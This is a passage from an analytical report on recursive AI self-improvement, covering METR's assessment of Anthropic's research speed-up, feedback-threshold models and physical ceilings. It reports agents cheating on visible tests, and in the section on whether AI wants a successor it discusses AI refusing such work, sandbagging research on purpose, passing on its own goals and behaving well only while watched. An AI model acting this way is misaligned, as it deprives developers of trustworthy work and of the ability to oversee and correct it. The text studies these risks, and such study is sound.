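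A laboratory that chose successors by their scores would risk choosing the systems that were best at cheating. Large numbers of copies working from a shared record could make this worse, since one accepted cheat might spread to all of them. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, much as Weco hid its scoring data from AIDE². Early warnings from honest agents can also help. In one experiment, a single warning in the team chat cut the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2. In another experiment, where the tests had already accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

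### Narrow and broad gains

Even a real gain can be too narrow to support the everyday claim. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into the loop. Getting better at speeding up training code helps a model produce its successor, but getting better at nursing or running a restaurant doesn't. The condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate therefore doesn't include broad capabilities.

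Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on how much each gain in algorithmic efficiency adds to them. Suppose efficiency doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, and these doublings add 10, 5 and 2.5 points to a model's score on a test of medical skill. Algorithms are improving faster, but the score still rises at a steady 10 points a year. If the gains shrank any faster, the score would rise more slowly even as AI research sped up.

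Gains might shrink like this where data is scarce or slow to arrive, as with the long-term effects of drugs. But the division isn't clean. Cunningham and colleagues expect that a narrow acceleration could include much of mathematics and programming, and that the gains might eventually spread to work that is harder to check.

The same problem exists within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as in making a finished model run more efficiently, and less with new model designs, which take many more resources to test. A system could therefore score higher every month on research benchmarks made up of tests that need few resources, without getting any better at the decisions that hold the research back. The fourth premise requires those decisions to improve.

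### Certifying a successor by proof

A test covers only the cases someone thought to include, while a mathematical proof could cover every case. This is why Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires a proof before every rewrite. But proofs about successors face a difficulty that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper on self-modifying AI.

Imagine a system that acts only when it can prove that an action is safe. It wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same policy and uses the same rules of proof. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because the successor will think of things that it hasn't. So it needs a general guarantee:

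- if the successor proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe

Since the two systems share the same rules, the first would have to prove that its own rules can be trusted. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this impossible for any consistent system able to do ordinary arithmetic. Löb showed that if such a system can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true", it can already prove the statement itself. A system that could prove, for every action, that the action is safe if it is provably safe could therefore prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones, which would make its safety proofs worthless.

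The system can still certify a successor that uses weaker rules than its own. But each successor would need weaker rules than the last, and after enough generations they would be too weak to be useful. One way around this is to accept less than certainty. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and, roughly speaking, learns to trust its own future beliefs.

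The Löbian obstacle does little to prevent self-improvement in practice, because developers release new models based on tests, without requiring a proof. It matters more for safety. In an interview for *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI* (Creighton, 2019), Ramana Kumar, a safety researcher at DeepMind, said he wanted to be able to let an AI system build another so capable that people could not work out in advance whether it was safe. People would then have to rely on the first system's reasoning about the second, and the obstacle limits how strong a guarantee that reasoning could give.

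### Whether it would want a successor

An AI system that can't be sure what its successor will do may prefer not to build one. The law professor Peter Salib argues this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. He accepts that self-improvement may be technically possible, but thinks most systems capable of it would have good reasons to refuse. People worry that a more capable AI with different goals could push them aside, and an AI system faces the same danger from a more capable successor. It will probably achieve less of what it is aiming for if a stronger system with different goals takes over. A system good enough to do AI research should be able to see this, so it should hold back until it knows how to pass its goals on to a successor.

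Suppose, for illustration, that a system can achieve half of what it wants by itself. A successor with the same goals would achieve 90 per cent of it, and one with different goals would achieve none. Building the successor is then worthwhile only if the chance that it keeps the goals is above 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 56 per cent. The risk builds up over a chain of successors. Even if the chance is 95 per cent at each step, the chance that the goals survive twelve successors is only 54 per cent.

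One reply is that a system could make small changes, altering one part of itself, testing the result and undoing the change if something went wrong. This would work best for edits to the harness. It is less reassuring when the successor is a newly trained model, because nobody can compare its weights one by one with the old ones. Kumar was sceptical of relying on limited changes even in principle, because he thought that working out which kinds to allow would take such a deep understanding of self-improvement that it would probably solve the whole safety problem. Goals are also harder to test than skills, because a system might behave well only while it is watched.

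Another reply is that AI systems may not care whether they continue to exist, since a program need not have the drive to survive that animals evolved. But this only partly answers Salib's argument, which also applies to a system that cares about its goals and not about itself. A system that wanted only to cure a disease might accept being replaced by a successor with the same aim, but refuse to build one that might abandon that aim. The argument fails completely only for systems that have no lasting goals of their own, or whose main goal is to do what their developers ask.

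The most practical reply is that developers already want a better model and can order the work. If the current model refuses, the laboratory can retrain it, use a different model or give the job to people. It can also split the work into pieces so small that none looks like building a successor. Open refusal would therefore probably only delay the work, at least while people still run the laboratory.

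Hidden refusal would be harder to deal with. A system that didn't want a successor could do the research badly on purpose, or try to pass on its own goals instead of the ones its developers intended. The developers could catch this only if they could check its work without relying on its own account of it, which they often can't do for open-ended research.

Even a system that accepted Salib's reasoning might not act on it. Many AI developers say they don't yet know how to guarantee the goals of a system more capable than people, but they are trying to build one anyway, partly because they expect their rivals to do so if they stop. AI systems competing with one another might make the same choice.

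## Whether AI is already accelerating its own development

AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, and in 2026 an outside team estimated how much this was speeding up one company. Faster progress doesn't prove that a human-level AI could improve itself until it reaches a limit, because the speedup could have other causes and might not last.

### Faster, automated and self-sustaining

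AI can speed up research while people still do much of the work, or it can do all of the research itself. Neither guarantees self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster even if staff, chips and other outside inputs stay fixed.

Imagine a laboratory that hires steadily and doubles its algorithmic efficiency every year. It gets an AI assistant that doubles every researcher's output but never improves. The laboratory makes faster progress for a while, but it also runs through the easier ideas sooner. The remaining ideas take more work, so its pace drifts back towards one doubling a year.

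Progress can also slow in a fully automated laboratory, as in the version of Eth and Davidson's example where each doubling of efficiency takes three times as much work as the last.

Research can also speed up a great deal before all of it is automated. In a February risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate and criticised it for overlooking speed-ups from partial automation.

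### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence of a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic let them use its models for free but did not pay METR. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that they could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

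METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. For its main measurement, METR compared how fast scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's benchmark index rose before and after October 2025. The result depended a good deal on the method.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
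|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A figure of 1.9 means Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously would have in almost two, while 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

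AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This claim is broader than the evidence, which comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. The tests are also becoming less useful, because the best models now get most of the questions right. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had said in August that its task-based tests no longer registered further improvement, which made it less confident in its estimate of the speed-up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about public models, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

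The acceleration is easier to see in Anthropic's internal models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could be read as showing an unchanged rate apart from one jump with Claude Mythos Preview. Adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. The internal models matter more for self-improvement because they are the ones that help with the next round of research.

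METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but was substantially uncertain. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers had seen "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions might come soon. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

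Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR considered the hidden evidence inconclusive, since much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

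There are other reasons for caution. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies if it criticised redactions. But it had already criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, which is some reason to trust its judgement.

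Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In a document released in August, it said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

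### Anthropic's figures on its own work

Anthropic reports gains much larger than twofold on individual tasks. It says its engineers added eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude, working with little guidance, succeeded at 76 per cent of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26 per cent six months earlier. Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to make training code run faster, again with little guidance. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

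These results are impressive, but the tasks are only parts of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a more telling comparison, in which Anthropic tested how well people and models decide what to do next in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 beat the human researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview beat them 64 per cent of the time. This suggests that models are getting better at judgement as well as at writing code.

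The figure of eight times as much code is hard to turn into a gain in research. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, it implies individual researchers are more than twice as productive. In a simple model, a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, each weighted by an exponent. If code has a weight of one third, eight times as much code doubles output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. With a weight of one half, output is 2.8 times as high. But this assumes the extra code is as good as the old code. METR found in March 2026 that people running software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard test.

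Asking staff how much faster AI makes them avoids counting lines of code, but people are poor judges of their own speedup. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a real fourfold gain would mean that the company would be just as happy to give up AI entirely if its technical staff could instead do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful. METR had similar doubts about an earlier staff survey, criticising its small sample and the framing of its questions, and pointing out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

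Controlled experiments would be more reliable, but they have become hard to run. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. METR's first experiment, in early 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers about 20 per cent slower. A second began that August with newer tools, but many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who did take part probably benefited less from AI than those who refused, so the results would have underestimated its effect. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time they spent on each task.

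### From a doubled pace to ten times the labour

A company that improves its models twice as fast overall may need its researchers to work far more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in a November essay. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the way that research and computing power combine:

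- effective compute = training compute × gains from better algorithms

Better algorithms have to account for all of the acceleration, because faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If compute and algorithms each used to supply half of the progress, and compute still contributes the same amount, algorithms have to contribute three times as much as before to double the total, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. If compute used to supply only a third, algorithms have to contribute 2.5 times as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

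Better algorithms come from a combination of researchers' work and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important:

- rate of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × compute for experiments)

If compute for experiments grows only at its usual rate, doubling the rate of algorithmic progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. The gain so far is 4 to 9 times.

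Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, as with the laboratory whose assistant never improved. Cotra guesses that, after several months of faster progress, AI must now be multiplying research labour by about 10. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would have to coordinate their work. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from their internal models.

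The steps make sense, but they magnify any error in the starting figure. The table below repeats the calculation for different METR estimates. It assumes that AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration and that half of the progress previously came from training compute. It leaves out the final adjustment for harder ideas.

| Overall pace | Pace due to AI alone | Algorithmic progress | Research labour |
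|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.08 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.32 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.72 times | 2.4 times | 6 times |
| 2.9 times | 2.52 times | 4 times | 16 times |

METR's estimates are therefore compatible with anything from a small to an enormous gain in research labour. The agreement with the staff's figure of 12 is weaker evidence than it seems, because such reports are so unreliable.

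Even so, if the middle of the range is right and algorithmic progress has become 2.4 times as fast without unusual growth in compute for experiments, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute must be above 0.5. At 0.5, compute would be enough of a bottleneck that extra labour could at most have doubled research effort.

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, extending the trend implies superintelligence within a year. A doubled pace is compatible with compounding, but also with an acceleration that will fade once AI's help stops growing fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

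### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out which of these is happening, in a calculation published in September 2026. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three numbers:

- returns to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1

They put the returns to research at 1, as in their earlier estimate. They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index, where past data suggest that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points. The corresponding value in the formula is 6.5. The condition then becomes:

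- 1 × gain in research effort per point × 6.5 > 1
- gain in research effort per point > 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent

The threshold is 15 per cent because at that rate each round of improvement is about as large as the last. If tripling efficiency adds 7 points and each point raises research effort by about 15 per cent, research effort roughly triples. With returns to research of 1, efficiency then triples again. If each point raises effort by less, each round adds less than the one before.

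One point is a modest improvement, about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. To estimate what a point is worth, Cunningham and colleagues looked back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and there was no conclusive evidence that AI made programmers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. If Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive over those 16 points, the average gain per point would be:

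- 4^(1/16) − 1 = 0.09, or 9 per cent

At that rate, tripling efficiency would multiply research effort by only about 1.9, and the next round would multiply it by about 1.4. The loop would speed up research, but the acceleration would fade. Cunningham and colleagues consider even 9 per cent generous, because the fourfold gain is probably exaggerated and because staff's work is only one input to research. To reach 15 per cent, the same 16 points would have had to make staff about nine times as productive.

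Cotra's estimate of a tenfold gain does not clearly pass this test, because it also reflects newer models with higher scores. Spread over 25 points, for example, a tenfold gain would average less than 10 per cent per point. But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, so recent gains could be above the average. If staff went from four times to ten times as productive within about six points, the latest gains would exceed the threshold. Nobody has published the figures that would show whether this has happened.

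The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on the returns to research. With the slowest published growth rate for algorithmic efficiency, 1.5 times a year, the threshold rises to 42 per cent, far above the estimated 9 per cent. With the fastest, 10 times a year, it falls to 7 per cent, and the estimated 9 per cent would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that self-sustaining acceleration is probably not happening now, but that their model does not rule it out in the near future.

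### Why Naam finds a weaker loop

The futurist Ramez Naam draws on the same model but is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. But dividing the threshold of 15 per cent by the estimated 9 per cent gives a gap of only 1.7 times.

If the other numbers stay the same, Naam's gap means that each point on the index adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second way of estimating this gain that can produce such low numbers. It starts from how useful it is to run better AI researchers instead of more of them. Data from 2023 suggest that one extra point is worth roughly the same as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of a model. The calculation then multiplies this by the share of research spending that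 goes on running AI researchers:

- 15 to 30 per cent × a spending share of one tenth = 1.5 to 3 per cent

The spending share is an assumption, because no company publishes it, but a share of one tenth reproduces Naam's range. The 9 per cent figure is based on what staff say about their own productivity, applied as a gain to research as a whole. In the second approach, AI systems that do research are only one input among several, so even a large improvement in them adds little while companies spend most of their money on experiments and people.

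The second approach seems better in principle, since a laboratory can't experiment faster just because its staff write code faster. But it assumes that companies have already found the best way to divide their spending, which is doubtful when the technology changes every few months. The share also seems to be growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If half of all research spending went on running AI researchers, the same calculation would give 7.5 to 15 per cent per point, and the top of that range reaches the threshold.

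Naam also argued in September that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's assessment has since weakened that claim. His point that companies may need better AI just to maintain their pace has held up better, and Cotra relies on the same effect. Naam still expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with other technologies, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

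### Recursive criticality

A model by the researcher Mikhail Burtsev helps explain why the pace of progress reveals so little about whether the process sustains itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for improvements in AI, similar to the number of people that each person infects in an epidemic:

- reproduction number = (possible gain in research productivity × share of it that reaches the next system) ÷ rate at which research gets harder

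Suppose an improvement could make later research 4 per cent more productive, but half of this gain is lost in testing, review and training, leaving 2 per cent. If the improvement also makes further progress 2.5 per cent harder, the reproduction number is 2 ÷ 2.5, or 0.8, and the improvement's effects shrink with each development cycle. If the laboratory then speeds up its reviews so that three-quarters of the gain gets through, the number rises above the threshold of 1, to 3 ÷ 2.5, or 1.2, and the effects grow even though the model is no more capable.

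In the simplest version of the model, extra staff and chips make progress faster without changing the reproduction number. A laboratory can therefore improve its models quickly even though every gain fades, or pass the threshold while its progress still looks ordinary. The length of the development cycle also limits how quickly the effect of passing the threshold becomes visible. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a cycle of six months, the effect of an improvement can at most roughly double in two years.

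Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback, starting in 2026. In the model, human-level AI means broad competence at a chosen set of tasks, and superhuman AI means substantially better performance at those tasks.

| Reproduction number | Years until human-level AI | Further years until superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (no feedback) | 24 | 72 |
| Always below 1 | 21 | 53 |
| Slightly above 1 for a while | 13 | 12 |
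| Above 1 for longer | 8 | 2.7 |
| Far above 1 for a while | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback and set the 24-year starting point to match surveys of experts, so the dates are not forecasts. The comparison between rows is more useful. Feedback too weak to sustain itself still brings superhuman AI 22 years closer. Strong feedback shortens the second stage far more than the first. In every row, research eventually gets so hard that the reproduction number falls below 1, unless a new approach makes further improvements possible.

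The threshold can also apply to a group of laboratories. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's improvements through published research, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.2, although neither could sustain the process alone. This is closer to Hanson's picture of many firms improving one another's tools than to a single project racing ahead. It also means that measurements at one company, such as METR's at Anthropic, could miss an acceleration that depends on several companies.

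### What forecasters make of the evidence

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, read the evidence as a sign that automation is close. It sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. Its forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the earliest forecast gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

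In May, Clark (2026) had made a similar but slower forecast in *Import AI 455*, putting the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more. In February, METR's Thomas Kwa had described a simple model that predicted 99 per cent automation in about 2032. Some of the gap comes from different definitions of automation, but the forecast dates have also moved earlier as evidence of a speed-up has arrived.

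Forecasts of acceleration have been more cautious. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate forecasts) estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters. Those odds look low given METR's estimate that Anthropic reached about twice its old pace within little more than a year, though one company's benchmark scores are not the same as effective compute across the industry.

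The short forecasts are easiest to defend for the automation of research, because models are taking over more research tasks and METR found no obvious obstacle in the next year. A rapid rise to far above human ability needs further support. The AI Futures Project forecasts little time between AI that can replace the best researchers and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. That would require automated researchers to keep finding improvements quickly as the work got harder, and the estimates of Cunningham and colleagues leave open whether they could.

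## Where the process would stop

Every real growth process stops somewhere, and AI improvement will too, even if it accelerates for years first. The everyday claim's seventh premise is that nothing stops the improvement before it reaches a limit far above human level. To test this, we need to know the possible limits and how high they might be.

### Six kinds of ceiling

A ceiling is a level of capability that the process cannot pass, whatever the reason. Ord lists six kinds.

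| Ceiling | Example | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | A perfect chess player who starts without a queen could still lose to a grandmaster | Nothing |
| Resources | The solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars | Expansion to other stars, which would be very slow |
| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows | A different kind of computer |
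| Type of algorithm | Neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI models, may make poor use of their compute even at their best | A different kind of program |
| Training data | Text contains little about skills that people can't put into words | New data from the world |
| Flaws of the starting system | A system with poor judgement about experiments may never find the one that would fix its judgement | Help from people or from another system |

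The process would stop at the lowest limit that nobody manages to raise. Ord points out that discussions of self-improvement sometimes assume it would stop only at the highest limit, and so treat the final system as all-knowing or perfectly rational. If it stopped at a lower limit, the final system could still make mistakes, and two laboratories that began with different systems might end up at different levels.

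### How the process could stall early

A system that can change only part of itself is especially likely to stall early. Chiang's self-compiling compiler is an extreme case. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) gives a short proof for coding agents that rewrite their harness while the model's weights stay the same. For any set of weights, there is a best score that the agent could reach with any harness it is able to write, so:

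- total of all future gains ≤ best score with those weights − score at the start

Suppose an agent starts at 20 per cent on a test, and the best possible harness would raise its score to 60. Its rewrites of the harness can add at most 40 points in total, so the gains must eventually shrink towards zero. Running several agents with the same weights doesn't remove this limit, and raising it requires changing the weights or the model's structure. The Darwin Gödel Machine fits this pattern, since its evolved harness scored about ten points higher when its developers swapped in a better model.

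Ord suggests that a system might also stall because of its own growing size or complexity, before it reached any optimum. Large software projects already have a mild version of this problem, because every new feature has to work with the old ones.

A strong feedback loop can also weaken as capability rises. In one version of Burtsev's model, each approach to AI research has a limit, and research gets harder at an increasing rate as capability nears it. If each improvement keeps helping research by the same amount, the reproduction number falls in proportion to the distance left to the limit. A reproduction number that starts at 3 falls to 1.5 at the halfway point and to 1 when a third of the distance is left. Below 1, the effects of each improvement fade.

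For illustration, Burtsev puts human-level AI halfway to the limit and superhuman AI four-fifths of the way. In this example, the loop would carry AI past human level but stop amplifying itself before AI became superhuman. AI could still get there through slower progress, and a new approach could move the limit.

Training data may impose another low ceiling, because much of the best data comes from human experts. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calls the level of these experts' work the "human-quality ceiling". Developers have improved their data mostly by bringing it closer to that level. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations for its AI. Above that level there are no experts to copy, so AI systems have to produce better examples themselves, perhaps by thinking for longer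 or by setting problems whose answers are easier to check than to find.

New research methods would create a similar problem. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of articles, discussions and programs written by people, but there would be no such material about a method an AI system had just invented. A model that matched human researchers on existing methods might therefore do worse than them on methods it invented.

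Forethought expects both problems to slow AI research without preventing it from accelerating, because they should lengthen every step by about the same proportion. If each step takes 50 per cent longer, steps that would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each is still half as long as the one before.

The arithmetic is right, but the handicap may not stay constant. Song and colleagues found that a fixed checker had more trouble with a stronger model's mistakes, so good training data could get harder to produce at every stage. However, Forethought notes that data in many areas is already close to the human-quality ceiling. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

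### How high the upper ceilings are

The physical limits are much higher. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how much effective compute could still grow. Effective compute counts better software as if it were extra chips.

| Source of improvement | Estimated room | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | A trillionfold | A comparison with the human brain, plus guesses about how far software could surpass it |
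| Better chips of the current kind | 200-fold | An estimate by Epoch AI |
| Better chips of any ordinary kind | 3-million-fold, including the 200-fold above | The minimum energy needed to erase information |
| More chips, using energy collected on Earth | 300,000-fold | A larger share of the world's electricity, and much more solar power |
| More chips, using all the sun's energy | A further billionfold | Solar collectors in space |

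The 3-million-fold figure comes from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information. At that minimum, one joule is enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. Forethought assumes that one arithmetical operation needs about 10 erasures, so an ideal chip could perform 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips in 2025 performed about 10¹³. Computers that avoided erasing information could in principle do better than the ideal chip.

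*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes such limits as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware". The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a physical system can be intelligent with far less energy than today's AI uses.

Other theoretical limits are too high to help much in predicting where real systems would stop. *Natural Intelligence* (2025) cites a calculation that the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations so far. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the strongest known theoretical upper bound on machine intelligence. AIXI is an idealised agent that considers every explanation a computer could express, and no real computer could run it.

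The estimate for software matters most to a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips, and it is also the least certain. Forethought starts from an estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while learning over a lifetime. Writing before OpenAI had released any GPT-6 model, it guessed that training one would take 10²⁹. If an operation in the model is as useful as one in the brain, then:

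- room to match the brain's efficiency = 10²⁹ ÷ 10²⁴ = 10⁵, or 100,000-fold

Software could then surpass the brain, since people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution had to fit the brain inside a skull. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that this adds a further factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, for a total of 10⁹ to 10¹⁵. The trillionfold figure is the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale. The estimate appears in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, whose author explained in a comment on the paper that it came from asking various people to guess how large the gains would be. He called the result "especially speculative" and agreed that the real range of uncertainty is much wider.

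It is also unclear how much intelligence a trillionfold gain would bring. In the data Cunningham and colleagues used, tripling algorithmic efficiency added about 7 points on Epoch AI's index. A trillionfold gain is about 25 triplings, or roughly 175 points, which is eleven times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. This extrapolates far beyond the data, and neural networks might reach their limit long before software in general does. Still, the estimate would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for today's software to be close to the best possible.

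### Limits on prediction

Even unlimited computing power would not make everything predictable. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring today's weather twice as precisely extends the useful forecast by two days, and measuring it a thousand times as precisely extends it by only about twenty. Some critics of the intelligence explosion argue that intelligence has a similar limit, because additional thought and data would improve anyone's decisions less and less.

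The researcher Kaj Sotala examined this argument in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016). Sotala treats intelligence as the ability to learn from little data which actions will best achieve a goal. A limit on prediction is therefore also a limit on intelligence, but people may be far below that limit.

Sotala's best evidence comes from a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters predicted world events more accurately than professional analysts with access to classified information. Their predictions 300 days ahead were better than other participants' predictions 100 days ahead. After the first year, they scored 0.25 and everyone else scored 0.37, on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.5. By the end of the second year, their score had improved to 0.07.

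An earlier study, however, found that experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. Sotala quotes a thought experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who asked what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. History would surely have been very different, but nobody could have known how.

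The tournament shows that most people are below the limit, but not how far the limit is above the best people, because superforecasters are human too. The 2016 version of the paper concluded that limits on prediction do not put "much of a meaningful upper bound" on AI. The abstract of Sotala's revised manuscript claims only that AI could still substantially improve on human intelligence, which the evidence supports better.

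These limits may also matter less for AI research than for politics. Sotala cites research showing that people become experts where similar tasks recur and feedback comes quickly, as in weather forecasting. Many AI experiments meet both conditions. A system could therefore become extremely good at producing its successor and still be unable to predict the outcome of a war.

### Why growth is unlikely to reach infinity

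How quickly AI reaches a ceiling depends heavily on the generation time. In the power-law growth model, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity on a definite date, because improvements feed back into research continuously. Real improvements have to go through a cycle of design, training and testing first. Ord proves that capability can then reach infinity by a definite date only if two conditions hold:

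- the lengths of all the cycles add up to a finite time
- the gains from all the cycles add up to more than any given number

If the first condition fails, only a finite number of cycles can happen before any given date, and their finite gains can't add up to infinity. If the second fails, capability has a ceiling.

Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. Suppose an AI system's cycles last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their total length has no limit, so the system's capability is still finite at every date, even if each cycle multiplies it by a larger number than the last. A second system has cycles of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which all finish within two years. If these cycles add just 1 point, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, its capability reaches infinity after two years.

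Ord illustrates the point with a simplified version of a 1985 model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. As in Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, AI researchers keep doubling the speed of their own computers, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. The total time is finite:

- 24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 48 months

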